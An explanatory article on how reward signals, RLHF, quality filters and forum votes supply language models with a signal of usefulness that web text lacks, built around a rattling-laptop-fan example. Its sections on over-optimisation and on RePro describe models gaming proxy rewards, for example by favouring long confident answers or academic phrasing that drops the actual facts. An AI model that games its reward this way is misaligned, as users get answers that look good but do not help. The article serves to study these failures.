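# How reward signals and human feedback tell language models what is useful when web text does not

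## What next-word training learns from web text and what the text leaves out

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers build it in two broad stages. During pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, most of it from the web. The result is called a base model. Post-training is all the later training that turns the base model into a product. It includes imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, some procedure scores them, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score is called a reward signal. Reward signals have come from votes, paid comparisons, clicks, software tests and later events.

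Web text seldom records whether what people wrote helped anyone, so developers need a second training signal. The best-known way to supply one is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model scores outputs by imitating people's judgements. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) traces the method's popularity to work on simulated robots and Atari games, where the learner had no access to the reward function and was trained on people's preferences between behaviours instead. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

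### The next-token loss

For a collection D of documents, where each document x is a sequence of tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, and a model π with parameters θ, the pretraining loss is

L(θ) = −(1/|D|) Σ over documents Σ over positions t of log π_θ(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

At each position, the model assigns a probability to the token the writer put next, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. A token with probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the total loss, while one with probability 0.05 adds 3.0. Chaudhari and colleagues derive this formula from the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The divergence between the text and the model equals the average loss minus the entropy of the text, which does not depend on the model. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's distribution equals that of the text. The formula does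 not account for readers or what happened to them.

In an invented example, the training text contains 100 forum posts that answer the same question about a rattling laptop fan. Seventy repeat a fix that fails, twenty give a fix that works, and ten make a joke. If each reply counts as a single token, a model that assigns them probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% has an average loss of 0.80, the lowest possible. A model that gave the working fix 90% and split the rest evenly between the other two replies would be far more useful to the laptop's owner, but its loss would be 2.42, and further training would push it back towards 70/20/10. Sampling from the lowest-loss model produces the failing fix 70% of the time, and always choosing its most probable reply produces that fix every time.

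Next-word training captures the statistics of language, but the user has a goal of their own. Chaudhari and colleagues call this an objective mismatch. It appears even when the facts are undisputed. Lambert prompted Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush's name and then continued with executive orders, gambling legislation and calendar trivia, as web pages do. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained version of the same model, gave Bush's name and the dates of his presidency in two sentences.

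### Usefulness as a difference between two results

To say that the working fix serves the owner better, one needs a definition of usefulness. Let y be a text and V the value to the reader of how things turn out (here, whether the fan falls silent). Then

u = E[V | reader gets y] − E[V | reader gets the alternative]

The E stands for an average, since people apply the same advice to many different laptops. Suppose that 30% of rattling fans fall silent within a week if left alone, and that 80% do with the working fix. If a silent fan counts as 1 and a rattling one as 0, the working fix has u = 0.5. The failing fix leaves the figure at 30%, so its u is zero, but 30% of the people who tried it now have a quiet fan, and some of them will recommend it. We also have to state the alternative, which may be no text at all or the page the reader would have opened next. If that page gives the same working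 fix, the post saves the reader only a few minutes.

A web page almost never contains the quantities in this formula. Most people who repair a fan close the browser and write nothing. Some do report the outcome, but in a message to a friend or in a laptop review six months later, with no link to the post they followed. Much of the remaining evidence is in private logs, such as a repair shop's tickets or a search engine's record of who came back with the same question an hour later. Reports of failures are even rarer, because a repair that did nothing is dull to write about and an advertising test that found no difference has no obvious place of publication. Even a complete record of what happened would supply only half of the formula. The other half is what would have happened with a different text, which no one can observe for a single reader. One can estimate it across many readers, ideally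 by choosing at random who sees which text, but ordinary publishing does not assign texts to readers this way.

### What prediction alone can learn

Web text does carry some evidence about results. People reply "that worked", post corrections and write reviews, and a predictor has to learn those patterns too. Suppose that fifteen of the twenty threads with the working fix are tagged "solved" in the title, as are seven of the seventy with the failing fix, because the rattle happened to stop. The working fix then makes up 15 of the 22 solved threads, or 68%. A model that had learned the whole distribution would give the working fix 68% of the time after a title with that tag and 20% of the time in general, so it can separate good advice from bad to a useful degree. But a model that gives the bad advice whenever the prompt resembles an ordinary thread has just as low a loss, and somebody has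 to find the prompt that brings out the better answer.

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose a more general reason why prediction might teach a model about truth. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, then working out whether a passage is reliable helps a model predict the rest of it. They checked the premise on news articles in which annotators had labelled each event as certain to have happened or certain not to have happened. About 2.1% of mentions were labelled "certain not", and two such mentions appeared in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance. This is suggestive, but reporting that an event did not happen is different from making a false statement.

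They then built a minimal version of the mechanism. Each training example contained two pairs of a subject and an attribute, such as a country and its capital, and the attributes were either both correct or both random. A model that detects whether the first attribute is correct can predict the second with more confidence. As the number of possible attributes grows, the average reduction in prediction loss approaches H₂(ρ), the binary entropy of the share ρ of correct examples, which peaks at one bit per example when half are correct. Small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, memorised the individual facts quickly and only later developed an internal direction that separated true sequences from false ones. However, "true" in this setup means the attribute that appears most often with a subject, and the most frequent answer to the fan question fails.

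*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) comes closest to a controlled test of the fan case. Krestnikov trained transformers from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In some corpora the errors were random, and in others all the errors in a given problem type followed one false rule. He measured the share of probability that a model gave the correct solution, counted against every wrong solution the error generator could produce, so a model that only copied frequencies would score 50%. With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59.0%, and smaller models trained on the main corpus showed no preference. With a consistent false rule, the share stayed at about half at every size up to 3 billion parameters, once solution lengths were matched. When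 the consistent error made up 60% of the data, the models preferred it in 72% of pairs, and when it made up 80%, they preferred it in 90% of pairs.

Krestnikov's choice of measure also matters in the fan example. If the seventy bad posts had named seventy different useless fixes, the working one would have been the most common single answer with only twenty posts, and a model that copied frequencies would have seemed to favor the truth. Krestnikov found that, for this reason, the usual test, which compares the correct answer with one wrong answer, overstated the models' preference three- to fourfold. His work is a single-author preprint on small models, he makes no claim about commercial ones, and one specially built false rule did lose ground to the correct answers. Still, one would expect prediction to preserve a mistake that many people repeat in the same form.

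Larger models have more text to draw on, and they seem to have a real but unsteady ability to tell what is true from what only sounds true. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, followed two openly documented model families, OLMo3 and Apertus, through pretraining. In one test, they showed a model statements that were obviously true or false, then asked about true statements that sound false, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. Performance jumped between saved copies of the same model instead of improving steadily with training. In another test, the example answers ran 1, 2, 3, and the model could either do the next sum or continue the series. OLMo3-32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion, while its results on common datasets stayed level. After identical mathematical post-training,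 a copy that had done well on these small tests scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, while one that had done badly scored 29.8%.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, makes a much stronger claim. It reports a proof that any model trained to predict the next token already contains a general reward model, which can be recovered from the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. The proof assumes that the training text consists of near-optimal demonstrations by experts. That assumption may be acceptable for a collection of good proofs or careful code, but it fails for the fan posts. The reward extracted from them ranks the failing fix first, because it treats what writers usually did as the best thing to do.

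*General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go* (Han, Pari and colleagues, 2025) argues that rewards should enter during pretraining itself. According to the paper, web text contains the results of people's reasoning but omits the reasoning, so a model can get better at predicting the text by learning surface patterns and then get stuck there. Han, Pari and colleagues tested the idea in Go on a 9×9 board. One program learned only from winning and losing, while another first imitated games by the top 100 players and then trained on wins and losses, with a penalty for straying from the imitated play. The reward-only program won every game against a program trained only by imitation. Against the program trained with imitation and then rewards, it won 66% of games when the penalty was weak and 92% when it was strong.

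Unlike the fan thread, Go has a rule that determines who won. Han and colleagues concede that starting from rewards alone is infeasible in natural language, because a random string drawn from some 40,000 tokens will practically never earn one. They propose starting with artificial tasks that have smaller vocabularies. They also accept that the two Go programs could end up equally good without the penalty and with unlimited training. The experiment is therefore evidence that imitation narrows later learning when something keeps the learner close to what it imitated, but it is weaker evidence about whether rewards could replace web text.

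Other researchers have added rewards to pretraining but still base them on the text. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), a model reasons before it predicts and earns a reward if its prediction matches the next token of the corpus. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) does the same with the next segment of a document, and *RLP* (2025) rewards reasoning before prediction on any text, including web pages, with no outside checker. These methods may well produce models that reason better, but on the fan question they would reward a model for reasoning its way to the fix that fails, because the next post usually contains that fix.

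### From the text to the result

If a text cannot show whether it is useful, the signal has to come from what happens after it is written. A person reads it, forms an opinion of it, and perhaps acts on it, and some result follows. Developers can measure any of these steps.

| Point on the chain | What one can measure there | In the fan case |
|---|---|---|
| The text | Agreement with other text; how well written it looks | The fix matches what most posts advise |
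| The reader's opinion | Votes, paid comparisons, thumbs up or down | A reader finds the fix convincing |
| The reader's action | Clicks, purchases, whether code stays in a project | The owner opens the laptop and tries it |
| The result | Test results, later events, a patient's recovery | The fan is silent a week later |

Measurements near the top of the chain are quick and take little effort, but they can be far from what the reader needed. A labeller comparing two fan fixes, for example, has no rattling laptop to try them on. Measurements further down are closer to V, but they are also rarer, slower and more affected by everything else in the reader's life. The result on its own is still not u, because three fans in ten fall silent anyway. The chain is shorter for some tasks, such as programming, where a computer can run the program and check its output without anyone having to judge the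 code.

### How post-training uses the signal

Post-training usually begins with imitation of good example answers. The loss is the same next-token loss, but a developer has chosen the text. The next ingredient is a set of preference pairs, each of which consists of a prompt x, two outputs, and a label for which output a judge preferred. A reward model turns these labels into scores. The standard version follows the Bradley-Terry model of comparisons, which Lambert writes as

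P(judge prefers a to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here r is the score that the reward model gives to an output. Training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the pairs. If the reward model scores the working fix at 1.5 and the failing fix at 0.5, the difference is 1, and the predicted probability that a judge will choose the working fix is 0.73. The loss for that pair is 0.31 if the judge chooses the working fix and 1.31 if the judge chooses the failing one, in which case training moves the two scores closer together. When about 73 in 100 judges choose the working fix, the average loss is lowest at a difference of 1.

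Lambert points out that this model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same number to every score changes no prediction. The score therefore has no natural zero. Given a failing fix and a joke, the reward model can learn that judges prefer the fix, but it cannot represent that neither would help.

The language model that now trains against these scores is called the policy. Its objective is to make the following as large as possible:

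average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average score of the policy's own outputs. The second is a penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref, usually the model as it stood before this stage, and β sets its strength. Lambert derives the policy that solves this exactly. It is the reference model with each output reweighted by its reward:

π_best(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

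In the fan example, the base model gives the failing fix 70%, the working fix 20% and the joke 10%. If their scores are 0, 1 and −1 and β = 0.5, reweighting raises the working fix to 67% and lowers the failing one to 32%. If the judges had instead found the failing fix more convincing by the same margin, perhaps because its authors sounded surer of themselves, the same formula would raise it to 96% and cut the working fix to under 4%. Post-training can therefore correct the proportions in the web text or make them worse, depending entirely on the signal.

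The formula gives zero probability to any output that has zero probability under the reference model, whatever its reward, and a very improbable output needs a very large reward to become likely. Han and colleagues object to this constraint in the dispute about pretraining. Removing it is risky in language, though. They note that models trained without the penalty tend to drift into gibberish that still scores highly.

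Where an automatic check exists, developers can do without the reward model. A verifiable reward is typically 1 if a program passes its tests or an answer matches the known solution, and 0 otherwise. Lambert describes how the developers of Tülu 3 used both kinds of signal. They trained it on about a million instruction examples, then on about a million preference pairs, and finally used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on about 10,000 prompts. No such check exists for the fan unless someone measures its sound.

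All of these rewards are proxies, measured quantities that stand in for the one that matters. Over-optimisation occurs when training optimises a proxy so strongly that the real quantity stops improving or falls. We can show this by adding another answer to the fan example, a long, confident page of general advice that repairs nothing. The base model gives it a probability of 0.1%, taken from the failing fix's share. Judges like it, and it scores 2. With β = 0.5, the working fix gets 66% of the probability and the long page 2%. Weakening the penalty to β = 0.3 looks like progress, since the working fix rises to 79%. But the working fix falls to 57% at β = 0.2 and to less than 1% at β = 0.1, where the long page gets 99%. The average reward rises each time the penalty is weakened.

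Lambert lists real failures of this type, such as verbose answers that score well without helping more, or rare tokens that a policy repeats because a quirk of the reward model gives them high scores. He separates these failures from overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones from the same source. Testing on new examples reveals overfitting, but it would not reveal the problem with the long page, because new judges with the same tastes would approve of it too. Somebody would find out that the page is useless only by checking the fans.

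## Quality filters and scored pretraining text

The simplest way to add a judgement of quality to a corpus is to score every page on some sign of quality and train only on the pages above a threshold. The training objective is still next-token prediction, but the proportions in the text change, and the model learns to reproduce the new ones. If a filter removed half of the seventy posts with the failing fan fix and kept every other post, the working fix would rise from 20% to 31% of the replies.

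OpenAI used Reddit votes as a sign of quality when it built WebText, the training corpus for its 2019 model GPT-2. It collected pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three karma, which is roughly upvotes minus downvotes. GPT-2 set new records on seven of eight language-modelling datasets without training on them, but it combined a large model with a new corpus, so it is unknown how much the karma rule contributed. Three karma means that a few people liked a link, perhaps because it was funny. Some of them may have read only the headline before voting, and few would have tried any advice on the page.

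Many later filters use ratings from a language model instead. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes FineWeb-Edu, an English corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens filtered this way. Its developers had Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct rate 460,000 random web pages for educational quality from 0 to 5. They trained a small classifier to predict the ratings on 410,000 of those pages and tested it on the other 50,000, treating Llama's ratings as correct. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, a model trained on FineWeb-Edu matched the final performance of one trained on Matrix, another open corpus, with almost ten times fewer tokens.

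The FineWeb-Edu score is therefore a small model's prediction of how a larger model would rate a page as teaching material. The prediction is rough. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) reports that the classifier's macro F1, a measure of agreement averaged over the grades, is 0.50 out of a possible 1. According to *CCI3.0-HQ* (2024), which applied the method to Chinese text, the scale focuses on grade-school and middle-school content. A variant of the rating prompt in *Sample-Efficient Language Modeling with Linear Attention and Lightweight Enhancements* (2025) awards separate points for instructional content, coherent structure and language that schoolchildren can read. On such a scale, a well-organized page on how electric motors work would probably score higher than a terse post naming the screw that stops the laptop's rattle, even though the laptop's owner needs the post. The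 MMLU gain shows that the model learned more of the material that exams cover, which is worth having, but the test did not involve any readers.

### Filtering in 2025 and 2026

The main alternative to FineWeb-Edu is DCLM. *Recycling the Web* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes DCLM as keeping the top 10% of a pool of web pages that has already passed simpler rules. DCLM ranks the pages with fastText, a fast classifier that works from short runs of words. The classifier's examples of good text were synthetic instructions with answers and high-scoring posts from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum, so Reddit votes also affect which pages DCLM keeps.

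*SmolLM2* (2025) compared FineWeb-Edu and DCLM by training models on 350 billion tokens of each. FineWeb-Edu did better on MMLU and two other tests of school knowledge, while DCLM did better on HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA, two tests of everyday common sense. A mixture of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM worked well. Which pages count as high quality thus depends on which tests the developer wants the model to do well on.

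Developers have since applied both methods to other languages. For the Arabic corpus in *Tahakom*, an educational classifier raised average accuracy from 34.03% to 34.70%. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) trained billion-parameter models on English and twenty other languages and found that the two kinds of classifier performed comparably. Data selected by an educational classifier trained only on English still outperformed the baseline corpus by a significant margin.

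These filters waste a lot of text. Nguyen and colleagues note that developers sometimes discard 99% of the pages they collect. Their method, ReWire, uses a 70-billion-parameter model to infer a page's purpose and write a better version, and a classifier then keeps the best tenth of the rewrites. Adding these to the best original pages raised a 7-billion-parameter model's MMLU score from 32.6% to 44.7%. About 82% of the added text came from pages that the filter would have rejected. The filter may have rejected many informative pages because they were badly written, or the large model may have added its own knowledge while rewriting them.

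### Labelling bad text instead of removing it

Discarding a low-quality page also discards the grammar and facts it shares with good pages. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) kept such text and labelled it, a method called conditional training. An automatic scorer rates each segment (a sentence of prose or a line of code). The method then puts a control token meaning "good" before segments that score at or above a threshold, and one meaning "bad" before the rest. The model trains on the labelled text with the ordinary next-token loss, so it learns two distributions, P(text | good) and P(text | bad). To generate text, the developer supplies the "good" token and samples what follows.

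The "solved" tag on some of the fan threads worked the same way, because the working fix was more likely to follow it. Conditional training tags all the text, and the developer knows which tag to ask for.

Korbak and colleagues tried this on three tasks. They scored toxicity with Detoxify, a classifier trained on people's labels of online comments. They scored personal information with a program that counts items such as email addresses, phone numbers and names, and Python code with a checker that counts violations of PEP 8, the language's style guide. They compared ordinary pretraining with five ways of using the scores.

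| Objective | How it treats low-scoring text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional training | Learns it after a "bad" token | Best overall trade-off between scores and general ability |
| Filtering | Drops documents with a low average score | Good scores, but the largest loss of ability on two tasks |
| Unlikelihood training | Makes its tokens less probable | Large improvement on toxicity, slight on the other two |
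| Reward-weighted regression | Gives it less weight in the loss | Slight improvement, with a clear loss of ability |
| Advantage-weighted regression | The same, after subtracting the score the model expected | Much the same |

Reward-weighted regression multiplies each segment's term in the loss by exp(R/β), the same factor that appears in the formula for the best policy in RLHF, so in theory it leads to the same proportions. But such formulas describe where training would end if it went perfectly, and the method has performed poorly in practice.

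Korbak and colleagues trained small models, with 124 million parameters, on 3.32 billion tokens of text. They drew 4,096 samples from each model and averaged the scores. Ordinary pretraining gave a toxicity of 0.0141, and conditional training gave 0.0011. They also switched ordinary models to conditional training after 50% or 90% of pretraining. Both remained more toxic than the model trained conditionally from the start. On personal information, the scores were 0.0013 with conditional training throughout, 0.0018 with the switch at 50% and 0.0023 with the switch at 90%.

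Korbak and colleagues conclude that learning good behaviour from the outset works better than learning bad behaviour and then unlearning it. Their experiment only partly supports this, because the model trained with labels throughout also saw at least twice as much labelled text. They left out reinforcement learning with a KL penalty because their attempts at it did worse than the simpler late training, so the experiment does not show whether conditional training would beat RLHF as commercial developers practise it.

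All the values in this method come from the scorer. Korbak and colleagues used the same scorers to train the models and to grade them, so the fall in toxicity is a fall in Detoxify's scores. The scorer for personal information counts people's names, and would presumably penalise a model for answering "George W. Bush" when asked who was president in 2006. The scorer for code checks whether it follows the PEP 8 style guide, which code can do perfectly and still crash. On HumanEval, which runs a model's programs against tests, the model with conditional training did worse than the ordinary one. Filtering was the only method to match the ordinary model, and it did so when each model had 100 attempts per problem.

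A scorer can also make advice worse even if it doesn't measure the quality of advice. Suppose that Detoxify passes sixty of the seventy posts with the failing fan fix, five of the ten jokes, and ten of the twenty posts with the working fix, because experienced repairers are blunt. After the good token, the model then gives the failing fix 80% of the time and the working one 13%.

### Selecting by a score and optimising against it

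Filtering limits how much harm a bad score can do. If a filter keeps a fraction f of the pages, no type of page can become more than 1/f times as common as it was. Long, confident replies that repair nothing made up 0.1% of the fan replies. A filter that keeps a tenth of the replies can raise that share to 1% at most, even if it scores them above everything else, whereas reinforcement learning with a weak penalty raised it to 99%. A bad score can do more harm in a filter that discards 99% of the replies, where the limit is 10%.

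A score used to select web pages has to be right on average about text that people wrote for their own reasons, while a score used as a reward also has to be right about text that a model has learned to produce because it scores well. In *RePro*, Yu and Xiong (2026) tested the same scores in both roles. They used reinforcement learning to train small models with one or four billion parameters to rewrite web pages for pretraining.

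They first selected original pages using two scores, trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on each selection, and averaged its results over 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Random selection gave 0.250, and DataMan, a model that rates text on criteria such as coherence and topic focus, gave 0.256. The fastText classifier from DCLM did much better, at 0.286.

The fastText classifier failed as a reward. The rewriting model's score rose quickly and stayed high, while its output drifted towards an academic tone. One original page listed five facts about the Gallipoli campaign of 1915, including the deaths of 43,000 British and 8,700 Australian soldiers. The model's rewrite left out every figure and described the text as one that "provides a detailed account of the casualties". The classifier had learned which runs of words tend to appear in good explanations, and the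 rewriting model learned to produce those words without explaining anything.

Yu and Xiong also tried a reward based on training influence, which measures how much a text improves a partly trained model on a set of reference tasks. This reward measures results more directly than the other two scores, although the results are for a model, not a reader. It stayed low throughout, and by the end the rewriting model had stopped changing the pages. They suggest that the signal was too fine-grained to optimise. Even a more direct measure of results can therefore give a model too little guidance on what to change.

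DataMan, the weak selector, was a usable reward only when Yu and Xiong combined it with three faithfulness rewards, which checked that the rewrite kept the original's meaning and format and was at most 25% longer. For a 400-million-parameter model, adding rewritten pages raised the average score from 0.190 to 0.217, but only to 0.195 without the faithfulness rewards. Without them, the rewriting model also turned the five facts into an essay and dated the start of the campaign to 19 May 1915, more than three weeks after the landings that ANZAC Day commemorates. The full method helped larger models less, improving one with 2.8 billion parameters by 3.7%, compared with 14.5% for the smallest.

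### Rewards inside pretraining

In RePro, the reward trains a model that prepares the text. Other methods reward the language model itself while it is still learning from web documents. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* gives all or nothing for each prediction. *RLP*, from NVIDIA and university researchers, uses a graded reward for a short piece of reasoning, or thought, that the model writes before the next token:

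r(thought) = log p(next token | text, thought) − log p̄(next token | text)

Here p̄ is a slowly updated copy of the model, which predicts the next token without the thought. If the thought raises the probability of the actual next token from 5% to 20%, the reward is 1.39. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small base model from Alibaba, training with this reward raised the average over mathematics and science tests from 30.3 to 36.0, while ordinary training on the same tokens reached 30.9. Most of that advantage was in science, as the two methods were only a point apart in mathematics. After identical post-training, the overall average was 42.5 with the reward and 39.9 with ordinary training.

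*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that the model match the document. The method splits the document into a prefix and a 128-token suffix. The candidates for the suffix are the original, a version rewritten by a stronger model, and up to sixteen continuations from the model in training. Another language model, already trained, scores the candidates, and training makes the best one more likely and the worst one less likely. The original or the rewrite usually scores highest early in training, but the model's own continuations do so more often later.

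Tan and colleagues continued the pretraining of a Llama 2 model with 1.4 billion parameters in this way. When they rewarded quality, the judge rated the new model's continuations better than the starting model's 86.3% of the time. Rewarding factuality raised the model's average on factuality tests from 42.3 to 57.6, and rewarding safety raised its safety average from 76.9 to 91.1. When the model trained on a single continuation of its own with no judge, its output collapsed into meaningless strings of words and symbols, although these were still safe. In a separate run from scratch, ordinary pretraining on rewritten suffixes raised safety from 85.2 to 96.7. Adding the judge raised safety only to 97.5 and mainly improved the quality of the writing.

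OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B supplied the rewards for quality and factuality and also graded most of the tests, so those gains partly measure how well the policy learned to produce text that GPT-OSS-120B rates highly. Scores on tests with fixed answers are a more independent check, and they improved by less. The average on standard benchmarks rose from 47.6 to 50.8 with the quality reward. With the factuality reward, the score on one multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose from 22.4 to 27.7.

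The factuality judge also shares part of the problem with web text, because it is instructed to assume that the human author's continuation is accurate and to accept any statement it supports. If the original post recommends the fan fix that fails, a model that repeats the recommendation can get full marks for factuality.

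## Forum votes as a record of usefulness

Some websites record what readers thought of each answer. On Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow for programmers, readers vote answers up or down, and the person who asked can mark one answer as accepted. Reddit and Quora also let readers vote on replies. OpenAI used Reddit votes on links to choose whole pages for GPT-2, but votes on replies show which of two answers to the same question readers liked more. Two answers with different votes form a preference pair that developers can use without paying a labeller.

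### Turning votes into preference pairs

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic were among the first to use such pairs on a large scale. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) added a stage called preference model pretraining between ordinary pretraining and the training of a reward model. They gave each Stack Exchange answer a score of log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, and added 1 if the asker had accepted it. On this scale, 7 upvotes give a score of 3 and 15 give 4, so acceptance counts for about as much as doubling the votes. They then sampled pairs of answers with different scores, which produced 5.8 million training pairs. Another 1.1 million came from Reddit comments, and 1.4 million from Wikipedia edits that reverted suspected vandalism.

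Askell and colleagues then trained the models on small sets of pairs from seven other tasks, including people's comparisons of summaries. With 500 pairs per task, the extra stage clearly improved accuracy in models with more than about a billion parameters, but the gain was smaller with 5,000 pairs.

Askell and colleagues got better results from labelling the forum's answers "good" or "bad" than from training a model directly on their ranking. They split each pair in two, put a label before each answer, and trained the model to prefer the correctly labelled version. This raised later accuracy by about 5 points with 500 pairs and 2 points with 5,000. They suggest that a new task may rank texts quite differently, so a model trained on the forum's ranking first has to unlearn it. They also had to keep training the model to predict the text of the better answer. Without that, it transferred poorly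 to new tasks, and they suspected that it was learning trivial features such as length.

Raw vote counts also favor early comments, which have more time to collect votes. Hugging Face's *Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP)* describes a collection that corrects for this, with 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 Reddit forums on subjects from cooking to legal advice. It includes a pair only if the comment with the higher score was also the later one, since an earlier comment might lead only because more people saw it. *ComPO* (2024) applied the same rule to a later Reddit collection, and *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) still uses four of the SHP forums for training and testing.

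A model trained on all of SHP predicted the winning comment 72–73% of the time. Accuracy ranged from 65% to 80% across individual forums, and predictions carried over poorly between unrelated forums, such as those on cooking and cars.

### WorldPM

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University used far more data to test whether reward models improve steadily with more forum votes, as language models do with more text. For each question, they randomly drew two answers with different net votes (upvotes minus downvotes), counting acceptance as one extra upvote. They labeled the answer with more net votes as preferred and trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. They did not use posting times.

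One training question asks how to make a typesetting package color custom C++ types. The preferred answer, with 14 votes, recommends editing a file in the software the package relies on. It warns that everyone who compiles the document will need the same edit and that an update could break it. The other answer, with 4 votes, suggests writing a separate extension. The training pair doesn't record which answer the asker tried or whether it worked.

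Wang and colleagues first compared the forums by training a 7-billion-parameter reward model on 800,000 pairs from each. They tested these models on pairs from elsewhere, where guessing would score about 50%.

| Test | Stack Exchange | Its mathematics section only | Reddit | Quora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' choices between chatbot answers | 62.8 | 62.9 | 55.1 | 60.2 |
| Correct against incorrect answers | 62.1 | 62.0 | 59.4 | 57.7 |
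| RMB | 76.7 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 66.1 |
| RewardBench | 84.4 | 83.3 | 77.0 | 69.0 |
| RM-Bench | 72.5 | 75.0 | 60.7 | 60.9 |

The choices in the first row come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. RMB relies mainly on judgements by GPT-4, while the last two benchmarks mix several kinds of test, including mathematics, code and safety. Of the three forums, Stack Exchange did best on all five measures. The model trained on Reddit predicted people's choices only five points better than guessing would.

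They then collected every usable pair they could from Stack Exchange, about 15 million, and trained models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on them. The results depended on the kind of test:

- On tests with planted errors, which also included irrelevant and incomplete answers, the loss fell as a power law at every model size. Each doubling of the data cut it by roughly the same proportion.
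- On objective questions, such as mathematics and code, the 72-billion-parameter model improved throughout. The 7-billion model improved slightly on two tests and got worse on some harder ones, and the smallest improved on none.
- On subjective preferences, more data did not help. The loss soon levelled off or rose, and the 72-billion model did about as well as the 7-billion one.

The second result is encouraging because a reward model trained only on popularity became better at recognising correct answers. The improvement required a large model, though, which already contains more knowledge of mathematics and programming before training on votes. That training may have taught the model to use this knowledge when comparing answers.

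### The explanation from style

Wang and colleagues attribute the third result mainly to style. Voters on Stack Exchange tend to favour longer answers, and the models at first exaggerated this tendency. Early in training, a model correctly ranked 82% of pairs when voters preferred the longer answer but only 57% when they preferred the shorter one. With further training, the second figure rose while the first stayed stable, so the model relied less on length. The judges in the subjective tests often liked long answers, so by their standard the model was getting worse.

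To check this, Wang and colleagues added differences in length, lists, headings and bold text to the formula that predicts the judges' choices. This considerably changed the results for the Chatbot Arena choices and GPT-4's judgements. The 72-billion-parameter model now did better than the 7-billion-parameter one, except on GPT-4's judgements, where it was still slightly behind. But more training data still did not help, and Wang and colleagues do not settle why. Style also had little effect on HelpSteer2, a set of comparisons by trained annotators, and the loss did not fall there either. Style can therefore explain only part of the result.

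Some of the subjective labels are also wrong. In one example from Chatbot Arena, a user preferred a false proof that if a divides b and c divides d, then a + c divides b + d. The other answer gave a counterexample, in which 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9 but 5 does not divide 13. WorldPM scored the false proof at −1.84 and the counterexample at 0.76, which corresponds to a 93% probability of preferring the counterexample. Wang and colleagues chose this example themselves, so it does not show how common such labels are.

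### Using WorldPM for later tuning

Starting from WorldPM also improved reward models trained on other judgements, especially when there were few of those judgements. Wang and colleagues trained two versions of a 72-billion-parameter reward model on the 7,000 comparisons in HelpSteer2. The version that started from WorldPM scored 69.3% on code comparisons, compared with 60.8% for the other version. It predicted Chatbot Arena users' choices 66.7% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the other. With a different set of 800,000 comparisons, both advantages shrank to about one point, and starting from WorldPM lowered accuracy on one mathematics test from 87.8% to 86.2%. Safety results were mixed.

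In a final experiment, the researchers trained a language model by reinforcement learning, using reward models with and without WorldPM. The trained model scored 64.5 on an internal coding test with WorldPM and 56.6 without it. On open-ended questions it scored 71.4 with WorldPM and 70.3 without, and on AlpacaEval, a public test, the two scores were almost equal. These tests follow methods that use a language model as the judge. The gains show that forum votes help a model produce answers that such a judge prefers, but the researchers did not measure whether users got better results.

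### What a vote measures

Many voters have presumably not tried the answer, but votes can mislead even if every voter has. Suppose the failing fan fix appears within an hour of the question, and 1,000 people with rattling laptops read it. The working fix appears a week later, and 200 people read it. One in twenty readers of each answer tries the fix, and everyone whose fan then goes quiet comes back to upvote it.

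Fifty people try the failing fix, and it gets 15 upvotes, because 30% of fans fall silent anyway. Ten people try the working fix, and it gets 8 upvotes. If everyone whose fan still rattled came back to downvote, the net votes would be −20 for the failing fix and 6 for the working one. But someone with a rattling fan has more reason to look for another answer than to return to this one. If only the successes vote, WorldPM's method trains the reward model to prefer the failing fix. The SHP rule leaves this pair out because the failing fix was posted first and has more votes.

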